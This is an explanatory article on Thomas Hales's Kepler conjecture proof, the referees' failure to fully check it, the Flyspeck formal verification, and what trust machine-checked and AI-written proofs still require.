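# Thomas Hales in the press on whether computer proofs can be trusted

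## The Kepler proof and the referees who could not finish checking it

Thomas Hales is a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh. In 1998 he and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, a statement about packing balls that had been unproved since 1611. Their proof relied on long computer calculations, and the referees (experts a journal asks to judge a submitted paper) gave up before checking all of it. Hales then spent more than ten years leading a project to have a computer check a proof of the conjecture one logical step at a time. In press interviews in 2013 and 2014, he argued that mathematics in general needs checks of this kind.

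### The conjecture and the 1998 proof

The Kepler conjecture states that no packing of equal balls in ordinary space is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Density is the share of a large container that the balls fill, in the limit as the container grows. The grocer's pyramid, which mathematicians call the face-centred cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74 percent. The astronomer Johannes Kepler asserted in a 1611 booklet on snowflakes that no tighter packing was possible.

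In his introduction to Hales and Ferguson's *The Kepler Conjecture* (2011), the volume that collects the proof, the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias explains why such a simple statement is so hard to prove. A packing has infinitely many balls, and each takes three coordinates to place. Each ball has a region of space that lies closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. A proof can't treat the balls one at a time by showing that none fills more than 74.05 percent of its region, because twelve balls can crowd around a thirteenth so that the middle one fills about 75.5 percent. The proof therefore needs a rule for sharing space between neighbours, so that looser packing nearby offsets the crowded spots. Lagarias puts the resulting problem at around 40 balls, or 120 coordinates, which is too many for general-purpose methods. Hales and Ferguson designed their rule, which took them 49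 pages to describe, so that the problem would break into pieces a computer could handle.

The proof works by elimination. If some packing were denser than the pyramid, it would contain a ball whose neighbours crowd it too tightly. That neighbourhood can be recorded as a graph, with a point for each ball and a line between balls that lie close together. Any such graph must meet a long list of conditions, and a program listed the few thousand graphs that do. A second program tested them one at a time. The exact geometric constraints are hard to solve, so Hales and Ferguson loosened them into linear inequalities, for which linear programming, a standard method, finds the best possible value. If even the loosened problem does not allow a density above the pyramid's, that graph cannot come from a counterexample. Some graphs had to be split into subcases first, but the computer eventually ruled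 out every one. A third program proved the nonlinear inequalities that the other steps depend on. Quanta Magazine's *In Computers We Trust?* (2013) puts the whole proof at about 300 written pages and an estimated 50,000 lines of code.

### Four years of refereeing

Journal referees had already passed one faulty proof of the Kepler conjecture. Wu-Yi Hsiang, a professor at Berkeley, announced it in 1990 and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, whose reviewers found difficulties in it. He then submitted it to the *International Journal of Mathematics*, which published the 93-page paper about a year after receiving it. Hales and others then published objections, including explicit counterexamples to some of Hsiang's claims, and most mathematicians do not accept the proof.

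The *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, invited Hales to submit his proof in 1998. Journals usually assign one to three referees, but Robert MacPherson, the editor in charge, assigned twelve. Gábor Fejes Tóth of the Rényi Institute in Budapest led the panel. His father, László, had worked out the first detailed strategy for the problem in 1953. *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004) reports MacPherson's Royal Society talk about what followed. The journal held a conference to start the process, and in 1999 the panel began work on 250 pages of argument and more than three gigabytes of code and data. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) quotes the editors' foreword, which says that most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University.

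Rerunning the programs would not have been enough, since a program that computes the wrong thing will give the same wrong answer twice. The referees retraced the reasoning behind each step, studied the assumptions in the code and ran some computer experiments of their own. They found no errors. "Everywhere they looked it was just as Hales said," MacPherson told the Royal Society, "but it was too hard to look at the whole thing." According to the foreword, the difficulty was the large number of inequalities "having little internal structure". Understanding one of them gives a referee little help with the next. MacPherson eventually wrote to Hales that the panel had run out of energy and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. Hales (2022) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the referees "became exhausted and quit".

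The manuscript caused some of the trouble. It was a set of separate papers, rather like lab reports, with notation and definitions that shifted from one to the next. MacPherson had asked for a revision, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. In his letter, MacPherson speculated that a clearer text might have brought the referees to a definite answer. The episode is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against refereeing than it first appears. A better manuscript would probably have helped with the written argument, though it's hard to see how it would have helped much with three gigabytes of code and data.

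People remember the verdict as "99 percent". Szpiro (2006), in *Proving the Proof*, traces it to July 2002, about four years after the submission and about three after the panel started, when Fejes Tóth reported that he and the other referees were 99 percent certain the proof was sound. According to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the figure reached the press in 2003. Dana Mackenzie's account in Science (2005) refers readers to an item in the same magazine of 7 March 2003. Szpiro and Mackenzie attribute the 99 percent certainty to the whole panel, but in MacPherson's telling, as Thomas reports it, the certainty was Fejes Tóth's own.

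None of them describes a calculation behind the number, and it seems best read as a manner of speaking. The editors' foreword gives no percentage in its passage on the review. It says the reviewers had "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of the proof approach" and believed that the approach led to computing problems of manageable size. That is a more limited claim than 99 percent confidence in the proof, because it leaves open whether the programs had solved those problems correctly.

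The *Annals* published an abridged version in November 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* scheduled the full proof for July 2006, according to the University of Pittsburgh press release *The Changing Nature of Proof* (2006). Early reports had said that the *Annals* would attach a note warning that the referees had been unable to verify parts of the proof. In March 2005, before the paper came out, Mackenzie wrote as if the journal had already printed this note. The published paper had no such note, according to MathWorld.

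### What the *Annals* decided about code

The editors set out their position in a general policy issued, according to Hales, at the time of publication. They had begun accepting computer-assisted proofs about a decade earlier, with teams of referees to check the computer sections thoroughly. MacPherson said the editors had hoped to build confidence in such proofs by verifying this one completely, but he told the Royal Society, "We failed."

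The policy, which still stands on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, splits a proof in two. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to one a computer can handle, in the traditional way. They may not check the computer part line by line. They look instead at what the authors did to keep errors out:

- against rounding errors, interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number with a range certain to contain the true value;
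- against programming errors, consistency checks and code clear enough that an interested reader can see it does what the authors claim;
- against hardware errors, repeated calculation.

The journal prints the human part and keeps the code, its documentation and its output online. Hales and Ferguson had already taken several of these precautions. They used interval arithmetic, and each wrote his own version of the algorithms for the inequalities so they could compare results.

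Peter Sarnak, an editor of the *Annals* until January 2013, put the policy more starkly to Quanta Magazine. When code is very hard for a single referee to check, he said, "we will make no claim about the code being correct." The editors hoped that if a result was important enough, someone else would write independent code to confirm it. Thomas compares this to experimental science, where referees accept a result if the methods meet certain standards and the real test is whether others can repeat it. In its *Guidelines for the Submission, Refereeing and Publication of Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2017), the American Mathematical Society likewise asks that independent researchers be able to examine all the relevant calculations.

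Taken literally, the policy means that the referees vouch that the theorem holds if the programs computed what their authors say. That standard would be acceptable for most experimental results. But few mathematicians doubted the Kepler conjecture even before it was proved, and the point of proving it was to establish it without such a condition.

### Computer-assisted proof and formal proof

The phrase "computer proof" covers two different activities, and Hales's later argument depends on keeping them apart.

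In a computer-assisted proof, people reduce a theorem to many cases or a detailed computation, which a program then works through. Poonen (2018) classes such work as human/machine collaboration. The best-known example before Kepler was Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which showed that four colours are enough for any map. Readers of such a proof have to trust that the programmers asked for the right calculation and made no mistakes. Constantin Teleman, a mathematician at Berkeley, told Quanta about a case from the 1990s in which physicists made a prediction about higher-dimensional surfaces. Mathematicians wrote a program to test it and, because of a bug, wrongly concluded that the prediction was false.

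In a formal proof, people write out the entire argument in a logical language, and a program checks that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Here is a very small one:

1. p (given)
2. p implies q (given)
3. q (from lines 1 and 2)

Let p be "this number is divisible by 4" and q be "this number is even". The rule behind line 3, modus ponens, allows anyone who has the lines "A implies B" and "A" to write down "B". A program can check the step by comparing the shapes of the three lines, without any information about division or even numbers. If somebody started from q and concluded p instead, the shapes would no longer match the rule and the program would reject the step. It would be right to do so, because 6 is even but not divisible by 4.

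Proofs in journals leave out most steps of this size. In *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of Hales's book of the same title, Lagarias compares a journal proof to the specification of a computer program and a formal proof to the program itself. Filling in the steps by hand would be unbearable, so people use proof assistants such as HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean, which are software for writing and checking formal proofs. In a typical session, as Mackenzie describes it, the user enters the hypotheses and the conclusion to prove, then picks a tactic, such as splitting the goal into simpler cases or applying a known theorem. The software carries out the tactic and shows which goals remain, and the proof is complete when there are none.

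Tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, so assistants such as HOL Light let only one small component, the kernel, certify a statement as a theorem. Every tactic has to work through the kernel's basic rules, so a faulty tactic will normally fail to produce a proof rather than "prove" something false. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that HOL Light's kernel has a few hundred lines of code and that its logic has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms.

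A formal proof can also contain heavy calculation, but each piece of arithmetic becomes a chain of logical steps that the kernel checks, which is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing. Readers no longer have to trust 50,000 lines of code written for a single theorem. Instead, they mostly rely on the kernel's few hundred lines, which many people have examined and which are used for every theorem in the system.

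### The start of Flyspeck

Hales announced his project at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Baltimore in January 2003, six months after Fejes Tóth's report and nearly three years before the *Annals* published anything. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of Kepler". Hales wrote in 2022 that he launched it "growing out of my frustration, in an effort to bypass the referees", and that a broader view of how central formalization would become also shaped the project. It's difficult to say how much of that broader view dates from 2003, but the timing is consistent with his account of frustration.

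The proof was also technically suited to formalization. Hales (2006), in *Introduction to the Flyspeck Project*, notes that it relies on relatively few outside results, which limits how much other mathematics has to be formalized first. Hales had no background in formalization. He went to computer scientists to learn, Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told Quanta, and he taught himself HOL Light. By January 2005 he had used it to check a proof of the Jordan curve theorem, that a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into two parts. Nobody had verified that theorem by computer before. He estimated that formalizing the Kepler proof would take about 20 person-years. In March 2005 Science reported that he expected to finish in about seven years. He announced the project's completion in August 2014, more than nine years later.

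## Why Hales trusts a machine check over referees

Hales announced on 10 August 2014 that Flyspeck was complete, and told New Scientist that machine checking had made referees unnecessary for verifying proofs. "Their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters," he said. The blog posts *Formal proof completed for Kepler's conjecture on sphere packing* and M-Phi's *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* soon repeated the remark.

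Eighteen months earlier, in February 2013, he had told Quanta Magazine, more broadly, that formal proofs are "absolutely essential for the future development of mathematics". The reporter also paraphrased his prediction that computers would one day prove large parts of a theorem in one go, with little human guidance.

One can accept any of these claims without the others, though press reports tend to combine them. A machine check could be more reliable than a referee and still take too much work for most papers. Computers could also become good at finding proofs that nobody bothers to formalize.

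### The argument from human error

Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, gives a short answer to the question of why anyone should verify mathematics by computer: carefully implemented proof checkers make fewer errors than mathematicians. (He exempts the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre.)

Hales's evidence is mostly a list of mistakes that experts accepted. Plemelj's 1908 solution to Hilbert's 21st problem was accepted until Bolibruch refuted it in 1989. Waraskiewicz published a theorem about plane curves in 1937, Choquet generalized it in 1944, and Bing found a counterexample in 1948. Enumerations are especially prone to error. Steiner counted 7,776 conics tangent to five given conics, but there are 3,264, and a table of knots from 1885 contained duplicates that nobody noticed until 1974. Repeating a calculation independently, which the *Annals* editors hoped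 would confirm difficult code, can also fail. Hales retells Richard Feynman's story of two teams of physicists who calculated the same wrong value for the electron's magnetic moment because their calculations were less independent than they believed.

The late Vladimir Voevodsky, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had an explanation of why such errors survive. He said that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct (quoted in Alper, *Mathematics and AI*, 2025).

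These examples show that errors get through, but not how often. The closest Hales's essay comes to a rate is a comment by Ralph Boas, a former executive editor of Math Reviews, that proofs are wrong "half the time". Hales and colleagues later called a formal proof in HOL Light "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than a proof published through peer review, but they also gave no error rate for either. It's hard to dispute that the formal proof is more reliable, but "orders of magnitude" is a guess.

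The second premise is that some proofs are too long for any referee to check, however careful. For the Kepler proof, for example, Hales wrote 50,000 lines of code and Ferguson wrote another 137,000 lines of C, many of them copies of one another. A later version of the four-colour proof needed fewer than 3,000 lines. According to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the programs explicitly changed the processor's rounding mode at least 400 times, and each change affected every calculation that followed. Some calculations that the text relies on were difficult to find in the code. Hales expected the problem to grow, and asked why mathematicians should stop at proofs of 10,000 pages when their tools allow a million. He mentioned a 1,500-page computer-generated proof, about algebraic structures called Bruck loops, that no human had been able to understand.

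Finally, a proof assistant checks every step, including those a mathematician would skip as obvious. Jeremy Avigad told Quanta that the computer "doesn't let you get away with anything". In the 2013 essay, Hales described himself as a formalist who accepts physical limits to the reliability of any verification, by hand or by machine. He is therefore comparing machine checks with referees, and doubts about the checker defeat his argument only if they are as serious as the doubts about referees.

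### The errors that formalization found

The referees of the Kepler proof reported no errors in what they had checked. The text the journals later printed contained some, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* lists more than forty corrections to it. Most are trivial, such as "start" for "star" or 0.2274 for 0.02274, but a few are mathematical. One lemma relied on a bound that an earlier theorem did not supply, and the repair needed new computer calculations.

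The most serious error was in the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the written argument. At one point the proof simplifies awkwardly shaped regions on a sphere around a central ball by sliding a group of balls around that centre until every region is a simple polygon. The sliding leaves the quantities that matter unchanged. Hales and Ferguson had not considered that a sliding ball might hit another ball before the region became simple.

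The repair takes about thirteen pages and shows that the collision can't happen. If two balls from different groups did touch, at least one line between two other nearby balls would have to pass through the triangle formed by the centres of the touching balls and the central ball. The proof rules out each possible arrangement of such lines. In one arrangement, three lines share an endpoint. Seen along the axis from the central ball to that endpoint, the two touching balls are less than 1.4 radians apart. But the other ends of the three lines all lie between them, and the two gaps between those ends are at least 0.7 radians each, or at least 1.4 in total, so the arrangement is impossible.

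This gap was in the refereed text, so it supports what Hales said about referees. It is weaker evidence for trusting the machine, because his team found the gap while preparing the blueprint edition, a more detailed rewriting of the proof, when they had only just begun to formalize the text. Having to spell everything out for a computer exposed the missing case before the computer checked it. The referees missed it, though an extremely patient one could have found it the same way.

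Hales and colleagues also write that they corrected "hundreds of small errors" during formalization. They don't say how many of the errors went back to the 1998 text, so the figure can't be taken as a count of what the referees missed. The formalization followed the blueprint proof, which Hales and his collaborators kept revising as problems came up, and many of the errors may have existed only in drafts.

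The program that listed the possible graphs had more than 2,000 lines of Java, and the referees had only glanced at it. When Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow formalized this part of the proof in Isabelle, the work uncovered a mistake in how the program exploited symmetry. The original calculation never reached the faulty lines, so its list was complete, though it had 5,128 graphs where 2,771 would have been enough. But the same bug caused two graphs to go missing from an early draft of the blueprint, which could have been serious because each missing graph is a potential counterexample that nobody has ruled out.

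The referees did fairly well overall. They rightly judged the approach to be essentially correct, but they were weaker on the details, which is where, by Hales's argument, people will fail.

### Correctness, explanation and the original proof

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes answered the New Scientist remark within days, in the M-Phi post. She welcomed machine checking but called Hales's optimism "a bit excessive". Her reply reflects an account of proof that she later developed in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, where a proof is a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists the conclusion until the argument forces them to accept it. She thought computers could take over part of the sceptic's role, but not all of it.

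One of her reasons is that a good proof shows why a theorem is true as well as that it is. Constantin Teleman had made a similar complaint in Quanta the year before, saying that if all you have is that the computer checked a million cases, "then that's a failure of understanding". Teleman was talking about computer-assisted proofs, so his objection applies to the 1998 proof whether or not anyone formalizes it. Flyspeck arguably made matters worse by his standard. Hales and Ferguson had done as much of the original proof as they could by hand before using the computer, but in the blueprint proof Hales embraced the computer and automated or dropped many of the laborious lemmas.

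But the rewriting also produced some mathematics that a person can grasp. The blueprint proof depends on the local annulus inequality, which concerns balls of radius 1 whose centres lie at a distance *t* between 2 and 2.52 from the centre of a given ball. Each has a weight of (2.52 − *t*)/0.52, so a touching ball counts as 1 and one at the outer edge counts as 0. The inequality is that the weights never add up to more than 12. Hales and colleagues note that it also settles two other open problems in geometry, which suggests that Flyspeck produced more than a certificate.

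Hales's best defence against the complaint about explanation is that he spoke only of correctness. He never said that referees' views on a proof's clarity or interest no longer mattered. Dutilh Novaes acknowledged that he could be read this way, and ended by suggesting that he may have had in mind people and machines working together.

That defence doesn't answer her point about replicability, which does concern correctness. She argued that a proof is valid only if anyone with the relevant competence can replicate it. Flyspeck can be replicated in a mechanical sense. A reader can rerun the main statement in about five hours on an ordinary processor. The nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, and a second run at Radboud University in October 2014 gave identical results. Repeating the referees' three-year seminar would have been harder. But rerunning a program doesn't let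 readers follow the reasoning for themselves.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it. That seems right, and it applies equally to anyone who trusts a theorem because the *Annals* printed it. Most mathematicians have not read the proofs of most of the theorems they use, so the practical question for them, as it was for Hales, is which authority makes fewer mistakes.

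Dutilh Novaes's other objection is harder to answer. A formal proof may reach the same conclusion as an ordinary one without showing that the ordinary one is valid, since, as she put it, "There are many invalid proofs of true statements." People must judge whether a formal version faithfully renders the original. Hales and colleagues concede that because they formalized the blueprint proof, they cannot assert that the original is free of errors. "The proof" in Hales's remark therefore has to mean the formal one. The twelve referees' opinion still counts for the paper they read, as does the later list of corrections. The same problem has since come up with AI. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. The objection matters little to somebody who only wants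 to know whether the theorem is true.

Voevodsky told Quanta that verifying a paper was becoming as hard as writing one, and that nobody gets a promotion for verifying. He dreamed that authors would submit a formal proof with each paper and that referees would "simply verify the statement of the theorem and verify that it is interesting". If the formal proof is the one under submission, this largely avoids the difficulty of deciding whether it matches another proof. Dutilh Novaes makes an exception for this kind of work in a footnote that mentions homotopy type theory, the field Voevodsky was helping to build.

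His version is also more careful than Hales's remark, because it leaves a person responsible for the statement. That responsibility matters, since Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts about 38 papers, among those OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, whose code does not state the main theorem.

### Whether mathematics needs formal proofs

Quanta explains Hales's phrase "absolutely essential" by the spread of computer-assisted proofs that nobody can check by hand. That is a good reason to formalize the Kepler proof but a much weaker one to formalize an ordinary twenty-page paper, and in 2013 the effort required was a strong reason not to. Hales wrote that year that proof assistants were still under development in labs and needed far more work before mathematicians would adopt them widely.

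Many mathematicians did not feel the need for proof assistants. Scientific American's *Thinking about How and Why We Prove* describes a conference session at which Hales asked why more mathematicians did not use them. The next speaker, Michael Shulman, answered that people do mathematics for understanding, not just truth. Harris (2021), in *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?*, also worried that machine verification might go from useful to obligatory.

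One exception came in December 2020, when Peter Scholze, a German Fields medallist, proposed that others formalize a proof of his so that a computer could check whether it was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the formalization in July 2022, according to *(auto)formalization, but why* (Lee, 2026).

In 2013 the worry was that a few proofs were too long for referees to check. AI has since made the case for machine checking much stronger, because there are now also too many proofs. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of new results, on which its models had worked for an average of about three hours each. Twelve referees spent years on the Kepler proof and did not finish, so it's hard to imagine journals refereeing papers at that rate. Around 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena, and OpenAI has retracted three of those without it because of a sign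 error. Formalizing a paper also takes much less effort now. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, give a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that needs nothing beyond Lean's standard library.

Formalizing a proof with AI has a drawback that Flyspeck did not have. At the conference session, somebody asked Hales about using a proof assistant on Shinichi Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He replied that, with the technology of the time, you had to understand a proof as you entered it. Formalization therefore used to guarantee that at least one person had worked through the argument in detail. That guarantee is lost when an AI does the work, so Teleman's complaint about understanding applies more strongly here than it did to Flyspeck.

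### The forecast

In 2013 the evidence for Hales's forecast was promising but modest. Hales was impressed by Sledgehammer, a tool that sends a goal in Isabelle to several automatic provers at once. In one test, three provers running for two minutes each proved 48 percent of 1,240 goals taken from existing formal proofs. The goals were small steps in proofs that people had planned. For a whole modern theorem, he quoted a prediction that formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take about "fifty years, with a very wide margin".

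Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, told Quanta of the forecast, "Maybe he's right; maybe he's not," though he called Hales the most thoughtful and knowledgeable person making the case. He added that if computers could one day prove every theorem we now know, mathematicians would find other things that computers can't solve, and those would become mathematics.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes how quickly the position changed. The essay is about autoformalization, in which an AI reads an ordinary mathematical text and writes the formal proof. Hales gives these milestones:

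| Date | What the AI formalized | Who ran it | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Prime number theorem | Math Inc. | People gave guidance whenever the AI got stuck |
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook | Josef Urban | 130,000 lines in two weeks |
| March 2026 | Best sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Math Inc. | About 500,000 lines, later cut to about 200,000 |
| May 2026 | A large part of 26 textbooks | Meta | Project called ATLAS |
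| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | Anthropic | 13 million lines in 11 days |
| September 2026 | A new result on the Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI | Released together with the result |

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, by comparison, took about 20 work-years and runs to about 500,000 lines. But AI-written proofs can be wordy, as the pruning of the 24-dimensional one shows, so 26 times as many lines does not mean 26 times as much mathematics. The eleven days are also calendar time, and there is no indication of how much computing was used. Still, one expert had expected the job to take about fifty years, and it took less than two weeks.

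In formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, the AI could follow the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995 and later work that built on it. It still had to fill in an enormous number of steps that the written sources leave out. This is a kind of proving, and close to what Hales had forecast. But the Fermat figures alone don't show that a computer can come up with the idea for a proof.

Other results from the same autumn show that Hales's forecast came true within fourteen years. The Navier–Stokes theorem was new, and so were the results in OpenAI's 722 papers, one of which concerns a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who include several leading figures in formalization, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

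If Ellenberg meant harder theorems by "other things", his reply has held up less well, since computers now prove those too. It holds up better if mathematicians change what they value. Terence Tao of UCLA has proposed something like this, according to *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Mathematicians have long given most credit to whoever solves an open problem first, even when the proof is very hard to understand. Tao suggests that they now give more of it for explaining results, building a community and opening new directions.

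## What a machine check still leaves to trust

A reader who accepts a machine-checked theorem still relies on things the machine does not check, however good computers become at finding proofs. The checker itself must be sound. The formal statement must mean what people take it to mean, and if a team proved the theorem in pieces, the pieces must fit together. Readers who care about a written proof must also ask whether the formal proof follows it. The Flyspeck team was open about all of this, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 have since made each of these conditions harder to take for granted.

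### The checker

HOL Light relies on its programming language, OCaml, to stop anything but the kernel from certifying a theorem. OCaml lets a programmer define a type of data and control which functions can create it. In HOL Light, theorems have their own type, and only the kernel's functions can create them. Robin Milner designed OCaml's ancestor, ML, for this purpose, as Paulson recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). The kernel's three axioms are ordinary ones: that an infinite set exists, that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input, and the axiom of choice.

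Hales and colleagues base their claim that such a proof is "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than peer review mostly on this kernel. It is small enough for experts to have examined it closely, and they have also formally verified its correctness. Hales and colleagues make an exception for a user who "intentionally hacks the system with malicious intent", which probably seemed far-fetched in 2015.

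Others then repeated the checks. Mark Adams recorded the basic steps of the main argument and replayed them in HOL Zero, a separate proof assistant designed with particular attention to trustworthiness. The paper says this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". That claim is too strong for the whole proof, because the version Adams replayed assumes the results of all three computer calculations. The first run of the nonlinear inequalities used Microsoft's cloud, while the Radboud rerun used different machines and took about 9,370 processor-hours. The matching results make a hardware fault very unlikely, but both runs used HOL Light and would have shared any flaw in its kernel. By 2022, Hales could report that at least three parties had checked every part: his own team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee.

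One part of the proof was not checked by such a small kernel. To show that the list of possible graphs is complete, Isabelle had to check about two billion graphs, far too many to do one logical step at a time. Instead, Isabelle translates the claim into an ordinary program, runs it, and accepts the claim as a theorem if the run succeeds. HOL Light's kernel does not allow this shortcut. For this step, readers have to trust Isabelle's translator and the software that runs the program, as well as the rules of logic.

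### The statement

A kernel can verify that a statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to read the statement to judge whether it is the Kepler conjecture.

The formal theorem concerns balls of radius 1 and keeps track only of their centres. A packing is a set of points in which any two points less than 2 apart are the same point. The theorem is that for every packing there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, the number of centres within distance *r* of the origin is at most

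π*r*³/√18 + *cr*².

Density does not appear here, so the reader has to connect the bound to it. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4π*r*³/3, so *N* balls fill about *N*/*r*³ of it. Dividing the bound by *r*³ gives π/√18 + *c*/*r*, and *c*/*r* approaches zero as the container grows. That term allows for balls that extend beyond the container. The condition *r* ≥ 1 is needed because a ball centred at the origin counts as 1 however small the container is, while the bound shrinks to zero with *r*.

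The theorem would have been trivial if its statement had put "for every *r*" before "there is a *c*". Anyone could then prove it in a line by choosing *c* large enough for each *r*, and it would not limit the density of a packing. A proof assistant would accept a correct proof of either version. The actual theorem lets *c* depend on the packing, which is harmless because density is a limit taken for one packing at a time. Hales mentions an informal calculation that *c* = 24,373 works for every packing.

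The symbols need checking as well, because "pi" in a formal proof means whatever its definition says. Hales and colleagues therefore proved an additional theorem that lists familiar properties of the main terms in the statement. For pi, the property is that

|π/4 − (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … ± 1/(2*n* + 1))| ≤ 1/(2*n* + 3)

for every *n*. Only one number satisfies all of these inequalities, so a reader who accepts the formal arithmetic need not trace pi's definition back to the axioms. The team also kept volume out of the statement altogether, which leaves fewer definitions to inspect.

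Adams set out how to audit the result. The auditor reruns the proof, studies the definitions, looks for axioms that somebody has slipped in, and checks that the system displays statements faithfully. In his view the auditor "must assume malicious intent", not just honest mistakes. Hales and colleagues accept that people must do this work, though they think any trained user of the software can do most of it. In their paper, they put the New Scientist remark more mildly, writing that a proof assistant "largely cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process".

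### Joining the parts

No single run of a single program has proved the whole Kepler conjecture. What HOL Light proved in one session was a conditional theorem:

*If the nonlinear inequalities hold and the classification of tame graphs is correct, then the Kepler conjecture is true.*

A graph is "tame" if it meets the long list of conditions on a possible counterexample. The session covered two of the proof's four parts (the written argument and the linear programs) and left the other two as assumptions.

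A formal proof can use outside software without anyone having to trust it, as Flyspeck did with its 43,078 linear programs. An example in the paper has three inequalities: *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6 and *x* ≥ 5. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding the first cancels *y* and leaves 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 5, which contradicts the third. Flyspeck used ordinary programs for the hard part, finding the right multipliers, and had HOL Light do only the multiplying and adding. Bad multipliers would not have led to a contradiction, so HOL Light would have produced no theorem.

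The nonlinear inequalities were harder to bring together. The team split them into more than 23,000 pieces and proved these in many parallel sessions, but HOL Light cannot accept a theorem from another session without redoing its proof. The team wrote a modified version that can. It computes a kind of fingerprint from a theorem and the full history of its definitions, types and axioms, and accepts the theorem if another session has saved the same fingerprint. With this version, the team combined the pieces into one theorem that matches the first assumption exactly. Readers have to trust the modification, though the team used it only to combine these pieces.

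The second assumption is less secure. Bauer and Nipkow had proved the classification in Isabelle, and no working tool could transfer their proof to HOL Light. Hales translated the statement and all its underlying definitions by hand, and HOL Light accepts the translated statement without proof. The 2015 paper called this the project's greatest vulnerability to error, but also described the translation as rote. In 2022, Hales called it "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

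An error in translating the definition of "tame" is dangerous only if it makes the definition too loose. HOL Light would then be assuming that the list covers graphs Isabelle never checked, one of which could be a real counterexample, and neither program would detect the error. If the definition were slightly too strict, HOL Light would only have had to prove more than necessary about possible counterexamples.

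The two systems use slightly different logics, but this is less of a worry. The classification concerns only bounded, finite collections, so in principle somebody could write it out as one enormous formula of "and", "or" and "not", which would hold in both systems or in neither.

Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a second translation in 2018, but in 2022 Hales still wanted someone to compare it with his own. He also cited experiments by Alexey Solovyev suggesting that HOL Light could verify the whole classification itself in about 3,000 hours of computing, which would remove the postulate. An error in the hand translation seems very unlikely after all this attention, but the project still relies on that judgement, which is the kind it was meant to replace.

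### The blueprint proof and the 1998 proof

Hales divides people who formalize proofs into scribes, who copy the original faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it. He counts himself a revisionist. The 1998 proof divided space into complicated pieces called decomposition stars. When he tried to describe them precisely enough for a computer, the text grew to nearly 600 pages and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 the mathematician Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it. This shortened the text but required longer calculations.

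The blueprint proof kept little of the detail of the 1998 proof. Its nonlinear inequalities are a completely different collection, and the list of graphs grew from about 5,000 to 18,762. Hales and his Flyspeck colleagues therefore decline to vouch for the original text or code. Flyspeck leaves no reasonable doubt that the theorem is true, but we learn little from it about the programs the referees struggled with.

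The blueprint proof is easy to match with the formal one. Hales gave each lemma a random seven-letter code that appears in both, so readers could find the formal version even after the team had moved or renumbered lemmas. The book skips some arguments, including the proof of one key inequality, and an unpublished 84-page appendix supplies them.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

Most of the recent AI-written proofs are in Lean, so the record of HOL Light's kernel is not evidence that they are correct. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Collatz conjectured that if you halve a number when it is even, triple it and add 1 when it is odd, and keep repeating this, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid.

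Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Some definitions in Lean build a new type of data out of existing types, and the kernel rewrites these into a simpler form before checking them. In certain cases the rewriting dropped part of the definition, so that part was never checked. A malformed expression there could yield a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on 28 July, after reducing the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix one hour later.

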